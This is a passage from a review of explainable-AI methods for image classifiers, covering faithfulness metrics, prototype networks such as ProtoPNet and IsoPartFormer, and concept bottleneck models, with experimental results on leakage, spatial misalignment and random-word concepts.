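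Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice. This has the same structure as patches A and B. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they say a lender who uses Shapley values should explain why dividing up the blame matters more than pointing out a useful correction.

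Credit notices are unusually easy to evaluate because the law specifies much of their purpose. No such rules cover a heatmap on a hospital screen, which a radiologist might use to find the disease, check the classifier for shortcuts or decide whether to overrule it.

### Is it worth looking for the best metric?

Other researchers are still trying to build better general-purpose metrics. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes one called AXE and tests it on a version of Slack's attack. AXE always scored the correct explanation, which named the protected attribute the model was using, above the manipulated ones. That helps an auditor looking for discrimination, but it doesn't show that AXE would give the highest score to the right two reasons for a credit notice, where several explanations can be accurate and the question is which to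 report.

Perturbation metrics for language models can penalise an attribution method just because its attributions cause the test to remove more information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this. Even after the correction, its curves differ between methods that find a compact set of sufficient evidence and methods that find evidence more broadly. The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which kind of evidence a user needs.

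Metrics also disagree on written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave different results for 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, without treating any one as authoritative. This is sensible for a paper that introduces a general method, since nobody knows yet what its users will want.

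A hospital with a specific question, such as whether its classifier relies on timestamps, can learn much more by testing for that directly than by looking at an interpretability method's average rank on 11 faithfulness metrics.

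## Do prototype classifiers compare images in a way people can follow?

The choice of faithfulness metric would matter less if the explanation were part of the classifier's own calculation. Prototype classifiers are meant to work this way. They compare parts of a new image with example parts learned in training, then add up the results to get an answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the design that most later ones build on, in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted a classifier to justify its answers as an ornithologist might, by pointing out that a bird's head looks like that of a typical clay-colored sparrow.

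### How ProtoPNet reaches an answer

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16. For the CUB bird photographs, it works as follows:

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a feature map of 7 by 7 locations, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The classifier calculates the distance $d$ between every location and every prototype.
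3. It converts each distance into a similarity.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match among the 49 locations.
5. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 best matches by that species' weights and adds them up. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

The similarity formula includes a tiny constant $\varepsilon$, which avoids division by zero:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

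When $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, so the total depends mostly on very close matches. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a head prototype for that species and the wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype. To show the user a match, the program enlarges the grid of similarities to cover the photograph and draws a box around the highest values.

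Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes while each species' weights stay fixed at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. This stage rewards correct answers, pulls at least one location in each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all locations away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the network's description of the nearest location in the training photographs of its species, so the program can show the user that location. The third stage adjusts the weights and shrinks the negative ones towards zero, so that the answer depends less on what the bird doesn't resemble.

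ProtoPool, from 2022, has a pool of about 200 prototypes that different species can share. Each species has a few slots, and training gradually narrows each slot to one prototype. ProtoPool scores a prototype by its highest similarity to any part of the photograph minus its average similarity over the whole photograph, so a prototype that matches everywhere gets a low score.

PIP-Net, from 2023, uses each of its feature maps as a prototype instead of keeping a separate list. A softmax at every location encourages that location to match only one prototype. The network is trained to assign matching patches from two altered versions of the same photograph to the same prototype. Its final weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a species.

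### The case for calling it interpretable

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these classifiers, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Chen and colleagues emphasise that post-hoc methods have to reconstruct what a network did, whereas ProtoPNet's explanation consists of the comparisons it used to classify the image. This is an advantage over Grad-CAM, and gaining it lowered accuracy on the bird images by at most 3.5 points.

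However, the guarantee covers only the last steps of the computation. ProtoPNet compares lists of numbers from a deep network that is as unreadable as any other, but it shows the user pictures of two wings instead. The sum can be correct even if the pictures mislead the user about what the classifier compared. On the FunnyBirds test, ProtoPNet's own explanations did worse than chance at ranking a bird's parts by importance.

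### A head that matches a stomach

The pictures are a fair summary only if ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet can score patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

In the first experiment, researchers changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, choosing the changes to weaken a prototype's match in one place and strengthen it in another. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards, with a higher similarity. The classifier still gave the right species, so a user could not have told from the answer that the match had moved.

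The attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, and on 93% for one based on ResNet-34. This count is generous, because an attack counted as a success if it moved any one of the top five prototypes anywhere else in the photograph. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

The other experiment is more worrying for ordinary users, because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, left those of the other 100 unchanged, and trained ProtoPNet on both sets. Something like this could happen by accident if a hospital collected images from several sources. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but 45% on the originals. The photographs of the second 100 species were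 identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the first 100, where accuracy must have fallen by about 70 percentage points.

ProtoPNet had learned to recognise some bird species largely by compression marks that people can barely see, yet its explanations showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts. That resemblance was not the main reason for the high similarity scores. Compressing random training photographs from every species restored most of the model's accuracy on uncompressed photographs, though the similarity scores still changed somewhat when the compression marks were removed.

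### What raters thought of the matches

These experiments show that the matches can go wrong, but not how often they look wrong in ordinary use. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained six prototype classifiers on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the matches.

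Raters found most of the prototypes meaningful on their own. They saw two at a time and could accept one, both or neither as a relevant, identifying part of the subject. They accepted 66% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95% of those from TesNet, a variant that trains each class's prototypes to differ from one another.

The matches scored much lower. Raters shown an important prototype beside the region it had matched accepted the two as similar 43% of the time for TesNet, 40% for ProtoPNet and 32% for ProtoPool. They again judged two examples at once, and some may have marked only the better one, which would make these figures too low. Still, 40% is poor for a method whose whole explanation is that part of an image looks like a prototype.

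Davoodi and colleagues also tested the usual practice of showing only the ten most active prototypes. With those ten, ProtoPool would have given the same answer as with all 202 for only 12% of bird photographs. With 100 prototypes, the figure was 39%. ProtoPNet needed far fewer prototypes to reproduce its original answers.

The next experiment used photographs for which ten prototypes were enough. Participants guessed the classifier's answer from the explanation and were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. But every prototype came with a class number and a confidence score, so participants could do well by choosing the class number that appeared most often near the top, without comparing any birds.

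### What lies outside the box

Even when two patches look alike, their similarity may come from something outside them. ProtoPNet compares locations in its last feature map, and by then each location depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the box shown to the user. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map $s$ that anyone could cause by altering only the pixels outside the highlighted region:

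$$\Delta = \max_{\bar x}\,\lVert s(x) - s(\bar x)\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph and $\bar x$ is a version that differs only outside that region. If $\Delta$ is zero, the surroundings have no effect on the match.

Nobody can try every possible alteration, so Sacha and colleagues search for one that weakens the strongest match as much as possible. They record how far the box moves, how much the similarity drops, and how many prototypes from other species overtake the original one. In one example the similarity dropped by 75%, although nothing inside the box had changed. Of the four classifiers they tested, ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box, and TesNet did best overall.

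Deliberate alterations show that the area outside the highlight can affect similarity, but not how much it usually does. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, instead added weak random noise outside the highlighted area. Similarity changed by 3.7% for ProtoPNet, 44% for ProtoPool and 0.03% for PIP-Net. The low figures are only limited evidence that a classifier ignores the surroundings, because weak noise leaves the rest of the bird visible and the classifier may still be using it.

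To reduce misalignment, Sacha and colleagues run each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also train on photographs with random blocks covered or filled with noise. Together, these changes reduced misalignment in all four classifiers, but the second run made training about 40% slower.

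### Does a prototype stay on one body part?

A user who sees a prototype of a beak will expect it to match beaks in other photographs. In 2023 Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed two scores to measure whether prototypes match this consistently, using the body parts people had marked on the CUB photographs.

For prototype $j$, take the test photographs of its species that show body part $k$, and let $a_{jk}$ be the share of them in which the matched region contains that part. The prototype counts as consistent if this share reaches a threshold $\mu$, usually 0.8, for at least one body part. The consistency score is the share of all $M$ prototypes that pass:

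$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k a_{jk}\ge\mu\Big]$$

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, all showing the beak and a wing. A prototype that matches the beak in 27 of them has a share of 0.9 and passes, while one that matches the beak in 18 and the wing in 12 has a share of 0.6 and fails. The stability score measures how often the matched region still contains the same body parts after random noise is added to the photograph.

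Schlinge and colleagues used an adapted consistency score to measure whether a prototype corresponds to the same body part across photographs, counting those in which it was among the five most active prototypes. PIP-Net scored highest, but all the classifiers scored low. PIP-Net's designers had reported much better agreement with body parts, but they used the ten training images that matched each prototype most closely. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond to a single part only when the match is nearly perfect.

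### Twenty-two metrics, three classifiers

Consistency was one of 22 metrics in the study by Schlinge and colleagues, 13 of them new. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on birds, cars, animals photographed against varied backgrounds, and a task in which the classifier had to name an animal's visible attributes. PIP-Net led on most of the metrics. These are some of the results for birds:

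| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in similarity after mild changes to the whole photograph | 16.9% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Separation of the areas matched by the top five prototypes | 39.8% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Prototypes with at least a tenth of the top similarity | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

The last row shows that ProtoPNet's whole calculation would be hard to follow. Most of those 1,348 matches hardly affect the winning species' score, but a full account of why the other 199 species lost would have to include them. PIP-Net's 68 is far fewer, but still a lot of comparisons to check for one photograph.

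PIP-Net's lead in the first two rows partly reflects its training. It learns to assign the same prototype to altered versions of a patch, which is nearly what the first row tests, and its softmax discourages two prototypes from matching the same location. These properties are useful, but they don't show that people would find its matches more convincing.

In ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, Schlinge and colleagues found that the vectors for a bird's top prototypes pointed in almost the same direction. That makes it doubtful whether a "head" and a "wing" prototype represent different things, although ProtoPNet compares vectors by distance, not direction, and its formula magnifies small differences. The prototypes also mixed bird and background. A pruning step proposed with ProtoPNet to remove background prototypes hardly reduced the share of the highlighted area that fell on the background. Pruning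 deletes whole prototypes, so it can't remove the background from one that also covers part of the bird.

None of the three models reached its published accuracy in this comparison. Schlinge and colleagues gave them all a feature map of 7 by 7 locations, instead of the 28 by 28 originally used for PIP-Net, and attribute PIP-Net's shortfall of about 8% to this. The other two fell short partly because of shorter prototypes and a different training set. Better-trained versions might have cleaner prototypes. PIP-Net did well despite the smaller feature map, so its lead is probably real.

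### Encoding each part on its own

Many newer prototype classifiers use vision transformers, whose attention step makes it even less safe to assume that a match depends on the highlighted part. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this assumption by painting over each highlighted part with a plain colour and measuring how much evidence the classifier still credited to it. In a transformer version of ProtoPNet, 84% of the evidence remained after the part was painted over.

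Tomczyk and colleagues also processed each highlighted region separately, so that no information could pass between regions. ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell from 83% to 43%, and retraining its last layers under this restriction raised it only to 54%. ProtoViT, a more recent design, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%. The painted-over parts are clearer evidence, because part of the fall here may come from the networks never having trained on isolated fragments. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the fall as the share of the decision that depends on information from outside the regions.

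Two designs from 2025 each solve part of the problem. Zhijie Zhu and colleagues build prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network, which keeps each prototype on the same body part much more reliably but doesn't stop the leakage. Sum-of-Parts processes groups of image patches separately, so it leaks very little. But it chooses new groups for every image, and the groups overlap almost completely, so users have no fixed parts to learn.

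The classifier that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, IsoPartFormer, combines fixed parts with separate processing. It first finds the bird and divides it into up to six parts, which it has learned without part labels. A transformer then processes each part alone, and each pair of parts together. The score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = s\sum_k w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)+\frac{s'}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big)$$

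Here $f_k$ describes part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is the class's prototype for that part, and $w_k$ is the part's share of the bird's area. In the second sum, $f_{uv}$ describes a pair of parts, $Q_{c,uv}$ is the class's prototype for that pair, and $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of pairs. The scales $s$ and $s'$ are learned in training. A perfect match has a cosine of 1 and contributes zero. Any other match adds a penalty, and the model predicts the class with the smallest total penalty. Each class has at most 21 terms.

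These are the results on CUB. The last column is the rank correlation between how much each part supposedly contributed and what happened when Tomczyk and colleagues removed it:

| Classifier | Consistency | Stability | Evidence left without the part | Claimed and actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer) | 2.5 | 54.6 | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 | 82.5% | 0.11 |
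| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 70.9 | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 63.0 | 79.3 | 85.6% | 0.23 |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 | 5.9% | 0.94 |

The classifier by Zhu and colleagues has the second-highest consistency but the most leakage, so a prototype can reliably point to the beak even though most of its evidence comes from the rest of the photograph. Isolation seems to limit leakage in IsoPartFormer. When its team trained the same model with ordinary attention, 86% of a part's evidence remained without the part. In the isolated model, replacing a Brewer's blackbird's wing with a red-winged blackbird's changed the answer to red-winged blackbird, and only the terms involving the wing changed.

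IsoPartFormer therefore answers the criticism about surroundings almost completely, and the one about wandering prototypes fairly well. But it uses the whole image to find the parts, so their outlines could carry information. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by blanking out every part while keeping its shape, and accuracy from the parts alone fell to 0.7%, about the same as guessing.

Its design does less to address the criticism from Hoffmann and colleagues. A 40-layer transformer still turns each wing into a list of numbers, and nothing guarantees that two wings get similar lists for reasons a person could see. The link to real photographs is also looser than in ProtoPNet, because the prototypes are learned lists and the user sees the training parts nearest to them, but 99.2% of those parts come from the right species.

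Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 33 people, using tasks adapted from an earlier set of experiments called HIVE. In one task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 43% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40% with Grad-CAM, 39% with ProtoViT and 25% with PDiscoFormer, which is no better than guessing. IsoPartFormer's lead was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. Participants picked the same species as the model 52% of the time with IsoPartFormer, the highest rate of the four, and 38% of the time with Grad-CAM.

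In the other task, participants judged from a single explanation whether the classifier was right. Their balanced accuracy was highest with Grad-CAM, at 65%, and was 53% with IsoPartFormer, compared with 50% for guessing. Both tasks' rankings are uncertain because each method had only 99 answers per task, but the study provides little evidence that people spot a classifier's mistakes more easily when its explanation is faithful.

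## Do concept bottleneck models use the concepts they name?

IsoPartFormer can show that a bird's wing affected its answer, but not whether the wing's colour, pattern or shape mattered. Concept bottleneck models name such properties. They first predict a list of named concepts, then predict the class from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this older idea to modern deep networks. They valued it mainly because a user who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see whether the answer changes.

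### From a photograph to 112 attributes

To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept. For the CUB bird photographs, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a linear layer that turned the attribute scores into scores for 200 species. A second model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs.

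A small version with three concepts and two species shows how a correction works. Let $r$, $c$ and $b$ be the model's scores for "red body", "crest" and "black face", each between 0 and 1, and suppose that training produced these formulas:

$$\text{cardinal} = 2r + 3c + 2b, \qquad \text{summer tanager} = 4r - 2c - 2b$$

In one photograph, a cardinal has flattened its crest and its face is in shadow, so the model gives 0.9 for the red body but only 0.1 for the crest and 0.2 for the black face. The cardinal then scores 2.5 and the tanager 3.0, and the model predicts "summer tanager". If a birdwatcher who can make out the crest changes its value from 0.1 to 1, the cardinal's score rises to 5.2, the tanager's falls to 1.2, and the prediction changes to "cardinal".

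Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps. Independent training teaches them separately, and the second step learns from the true concepts in the dataset. Sequential training teaches the first step, then trains the second on its predictions. Joint training teaches both at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where each $L$ measures the error in one kind of prediction. A small $\lambda$ lets the network give up some accuracy on the concepts to get more classes right.

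All three versions predicted the bird attributes with an error of about 3%, though they classified species somewhat less accurately than an ordinary network. But the second step usually receives a number for each concept instead of a yes or no, and that number can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Predicting the attributes accurately therefore doesn't show that the models use the concepts they name.

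### What else a score for "crest" can carry

Northern cardinals and cedar waxwings both have crests. Suppose a model scores "crest" at 0.95 for cardinals and 0.85 for waxwings. Both scores count as correct because they round to 1, but the step that predicts species from these scores can use the gap between them to tell the birds apart. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to the presence of a crest, which doesn't distinguish the two species.

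Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the class $y$ that the soft scores $\hat c$ add to the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the class. If the two crested species are equally common, knowing only that the bird has a crest leaves one bit of uncertainty. The soft score removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

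Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of leakage in the knee X-ray task. They trained models with a single concept each and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept. On a 0 to 3 grade scale, the jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the true values gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. An estimate of one concept can hardly predict the grade that much better than the true value unless it also contains other information. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those for the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

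Separate training doesn't prevent leakage, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

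The scores were useful because they reflected how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a score that always rounds to "no" carries information about the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the model a spare unit to absorb missing concepts and forcing the scores to be uncorrelated, but neither stopped the leakage.

The obvious remedy is to round the concept scores before the second step, but this tends to reduce accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the loss to concept sets that omit information the task needs and to concept predictors that are too simple. The paper adds a side channel, a separate route from the image to the class, to carry the missing information. It also has the model predict concepts one after another, so that each can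 depend on those before it. Both changes closed the accuracy gap without making corrections to the concepts less effective. But the side channel bypasses the bottleneck, so the listed concepts no longer fully account for the predicted class.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, show how much soft scores can hide when the concept set is poor. They trained six models of this kind on several datasets, including PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. These are the shares of images classified correctly:

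| Model | CUB birds | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73% | 77% |
| Soft concepts (three models) | 70–74% | 71–75% |
| Yes-or-no concepts (three models) | 72–73% | 9–10% |

On PartImageNet, a classifier trained on the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. Most of the soft models' accuracy therefore came from something other than which parts were present, even though their concept predictions were at least 98% accurate. On the bird dataset, where the concepts are detailed enough for the task, rounding the concept predictions reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

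Alshami and colleagues' leakage score was close to zero for the yes-or-no models and higher for the soft ones. The accuracy figures are better evidence about leakage, because the score compares each concept with the class separately and then averages the results, so it could miss small leaks that add up over 40 concepts.

### Concepts from a language model

Koh's design needs concept labels for every training image, which are expensive. Newer versions avoid them by combining a language model with CLIP, the network that matches images with text. The label-free concept bottleneck model from 2023, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it, works like this:

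1. A language model suggests concepts for the classes, and a filter removes unsuitable ones.
2. CLIP scores how well each concept matches each training image.
3. A linear layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce those scores.
4. Another linear layer, with few non-zero weights, turns the concept scores into class scores.

Other versions use CLIP's scores directly. CLIP turns the image $x$ and the phrase $t_k$ into lists of equal length, and the score is their dot product:

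$$s_k = I(x)\cdot T(t_k)$$

*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest visual features that distinguish, say, a cardinal from other birds. Nobody has to label crests in photographs, but nobody checks that the score for "pointed crest" rises when there is a crest either. The designer also chooses the number of concepts. Jiang and colleagues point out that one earlier method used 10,000 concepts for the CUB birds and another used 32.

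### Why random words work

Jiang and colleagues also tested 512 random words in place of sensible concepts on six photograph collections: CUB birds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101, flowers and Oxford-Pets. They report that the models could still classify accurately, though they plot the results without listing the numbers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was above 85% with random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same image features.

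This follows from simple algebra. Let $f(x)$ be the $d$ features that the image network produces. If the concept scores are a linear function of the features, and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores, then

$$\text{class scores} = W_f\,\big(W_c\, f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x)$$

and the two steps amount to a single linear classifier. The reverse also holds if there are enough concepts. Take any linear classifier $V$ on the same features. If $W_c$ contains at least $d$ concepts that aren't combinations of one another, it has a left inverse $W_c^{+}$, and choosing $W_f = V W_c^{+}$ gives

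$$W_f W_c = V W_c^{+} W_c = V$$

So the "concept" model can reproduce the ordinary classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are.

Suppose there are just two features, and an ordinary classifier scores "cardinal" as $3f_1 - f_2$. Two Roman-law terms happen to have the scores $\text{magistrate} = f_1 + f_2$ and $\text{mancipatio} = f_1 - f_2$. Then

$$1\times\text{magistrate} + 2\times\text{mancipatio} = 3f_1 - f_2$$

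and the explanation would be that the bird is a cardinal because it is somewhat magistrate and very mancipatio. If the designer renamed the two scores "red body" and "crest", the explanation would look excellent and the calculation would be the same. Jiang and colleagues used a version of CLIP that represents each image with 512 numbers, so 512 random words are about as many as the argument needs.

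When random words do nearly as well as the named concepts, high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Tapli and colleagues go further and conclude that a model of this kind ignores its concepts. That is slightly too strong, because a small set of concepts, or a last layer with few non-zero weights, limits which classifiers the model can copy. CLIP's score for "red body" may also track redness.

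### Fewer concepts, or a kink in the line

One response is to use fewer concepts. Jiang and colleagues suggest a number between $\log_2 n$ and $d$, where $n$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of features. For 200 bird species and 512 features, the range is 8 to 512. Eight yes-or-no answers can give every species its own code, because $2^8$ is 256. More than 512 concepts can't add new directions to the features. Their method has a language model remove redundant concepts and request missing ones. It ends up with roughly as many concepts as classes, for example nine for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

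A short list of concepts is easier to read and limits which linear classifiers the model can reproduce, but it doesn't ensure that the concept names match what is in the image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more information about handwritten digits than one might expect.

Jiang and colleagues also measure interpretability, by asking a language model multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts fit each class and distinguish it from other classes. Their full method scored 79.3% on CIFAR-100. Removing the component that blocks concepts a language model considers wrong for a class lowered the score to 39.6% but raised accuracy by about two points. Some improvement in the interpretability score from this component was almost guaranteed, because one language model removed implausible concepts and another graded plausibility.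 The questions also leave out the images, so a classifier could get full marks for "pointed crest" without responding to crests.

Tapli and colleagues change the calculation instead. Their framework, CBM-Suite, puts a non-linear step into the part that predicts concepts:

$$\hat c = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the layers no longer collapse into one matrix. The choice of concepts now affected accuracy. On the 100 ImageNet classes, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, while the linear version's accuracy had barely changed. Adding ReLU lowers accuracy somewhat, but training the model to imitate an ordinary classifier recovers part of the drop.

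This is an improvement, but the model scored about 85% with sensible concepts, so it must still have scored around 60% with meaningless strings, compared with 1% for guessing. Meaningless concepts evidently still carry a lot of information, and Tapli and colleagues call for further checks for leakage in their final models.

CBM-Suite also includes a test of whether a concept set suits a dataset before anyone trains a model. It takes an image's 100 highest concept scores, converts them to shares $p_k$ that add up to one, and calculates their entropy:

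$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out, and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 match equally well. With an image-text model called SAIL, the entropy averaged 3.66 for sensible concepts for the ImageNet classes, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings.

Tapli and colleagues report a clear separation between sensible concepts and Roman-law terms for all four image-text models they tried, but their figures for CLIP don't show one. With CLIP, the sensible concepts averaged 4.479 and the Roman-law terms 4.480. On the CUB birds, the Roman-law terms did slightly better (4.422) than the real bird attributes (4.456). CLIP is the usual choice for concept bottleneck models, so the test is weakest for the image-text model that designers are most likely to use.

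### Does a head concept depend on the head?

Even if the concepts are sensible, have yes-or-no values and don't leak, a model could still predict them from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, while heatmaps for "leg color" missed the legs. This is only weak evidence, given what other researchers have found about heatmaps, and they acknowledge that the heatmap methods may not suit these models.

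*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct example. A standard model gave a probability of 86.4% that a bird had a grey forehead, and still gave 82.7% after the team removed the bird's head from the picture.

To measure this problem across a dataset, they introduced the concept trustworthiness score. For each concept and image, they find the peak of the concept's heatmap and draw a box of fixed size around it. The concept passes if the box contains the right body part, as marked in the dataset. If $q_j$ is the share of the images showing concept $j$ in which it passes, the score for a model with $m$ concepts is the average of these shares:

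$$S = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_m}{m}$$

If 40 photographs show a red head and the box for "red head" contains the head in 10 of them, the share for that concept is 0.25.

Huang and colleagues found that existing models did poorly, and suspect the cause is a step that averages the features over the whole image before predicting concepts. Their own model predicts concepts from part prototypes instead, and penalises a concept whose highlighted region is inconsistent. They report much higher trustworthiness on five datasets, although the model wasn't trained on the locations of body parts. The comparison isn't quite even, because the older models' highlighted regions come from a method such as Grad-CAM, while the new model's come from its own prototype maps. As with other prototype classifiers, a prototype match can depend on pixels outside the highlighted region.

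The training labels are another likely cause. The CUB attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network can then predict all 112 attributes perfectly by recognising the species first and filling in its usual attributes, which is the reverse of the intended order. That would explain why removing the bird's head hardly affected the predicted forehead colour.

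Recent results fit this explanation. Alshami and colleagues tested their six models on synthetic images of birds in which one attribute had been replaced with one the species doesn't normally have. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and detected the absence of the old one 50–61% of the time. Five of the six had predicted at least 95% of the attributes correctly on ordinary photographs. The synthetic images may differ somewhat from the models' training images, but a model that detected each attribute separately should have done better.

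However, learning attributes that many species share seems to make a network rely less on the background, even if it doesn't make "wing colour" depend only on the wing. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the concept models misidentified 48–50%.

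### A picture for every concept

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to make the first step readable as well. Their model cuts an image into parts and assigns each part to the most similar of a set of learned pictures, its prototypes. Each prototype comes with a list of concepts, and the image part takes on that list. The model can therefore print a table of everything that counts as, say, "blond hair". A concept is active only if some part of the image resembles one of the pictures listed for it:

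$$\text{blond hair} \iff (\text{looks like picture 1}) \lor (\text{looks like picture 2}) \lor \dots$$

The design prevents two common ways for a model to use hidden information. The concepts are yes-or-no, which prevents leakage through soft scores. The model also recomputes each prototype's internal description from its picture, so the description can't contain anything that the picture doesn't.

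A user who finds a wrong entry in the table can delete the prototype or correct its concepts, which changes the model for every future image. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured handwritten digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels. Removing the prototypes with wrong labels raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

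The table is less useful for birds. On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues didn't divide the images into parts, so each entry pairs a picture of a whole bird with its list of attributes. A user can check that the list is correct for that bird, but not whether "black wing" came from the wing. A neural network still determines which images count as looking alike, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network can match a head with a stomach. The evidence that people can check these tables consists of example rows, which look convincing for digits and simple shapes.

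### What a correction proves

Correcting a model's concepts can improve its answers. In the knee X-ray task, replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values lowered the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the dataset's labels. They call their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. With majority-vote labels, each correction also partly reveals the species, which a real birdwatcher could not do without already knowing it.

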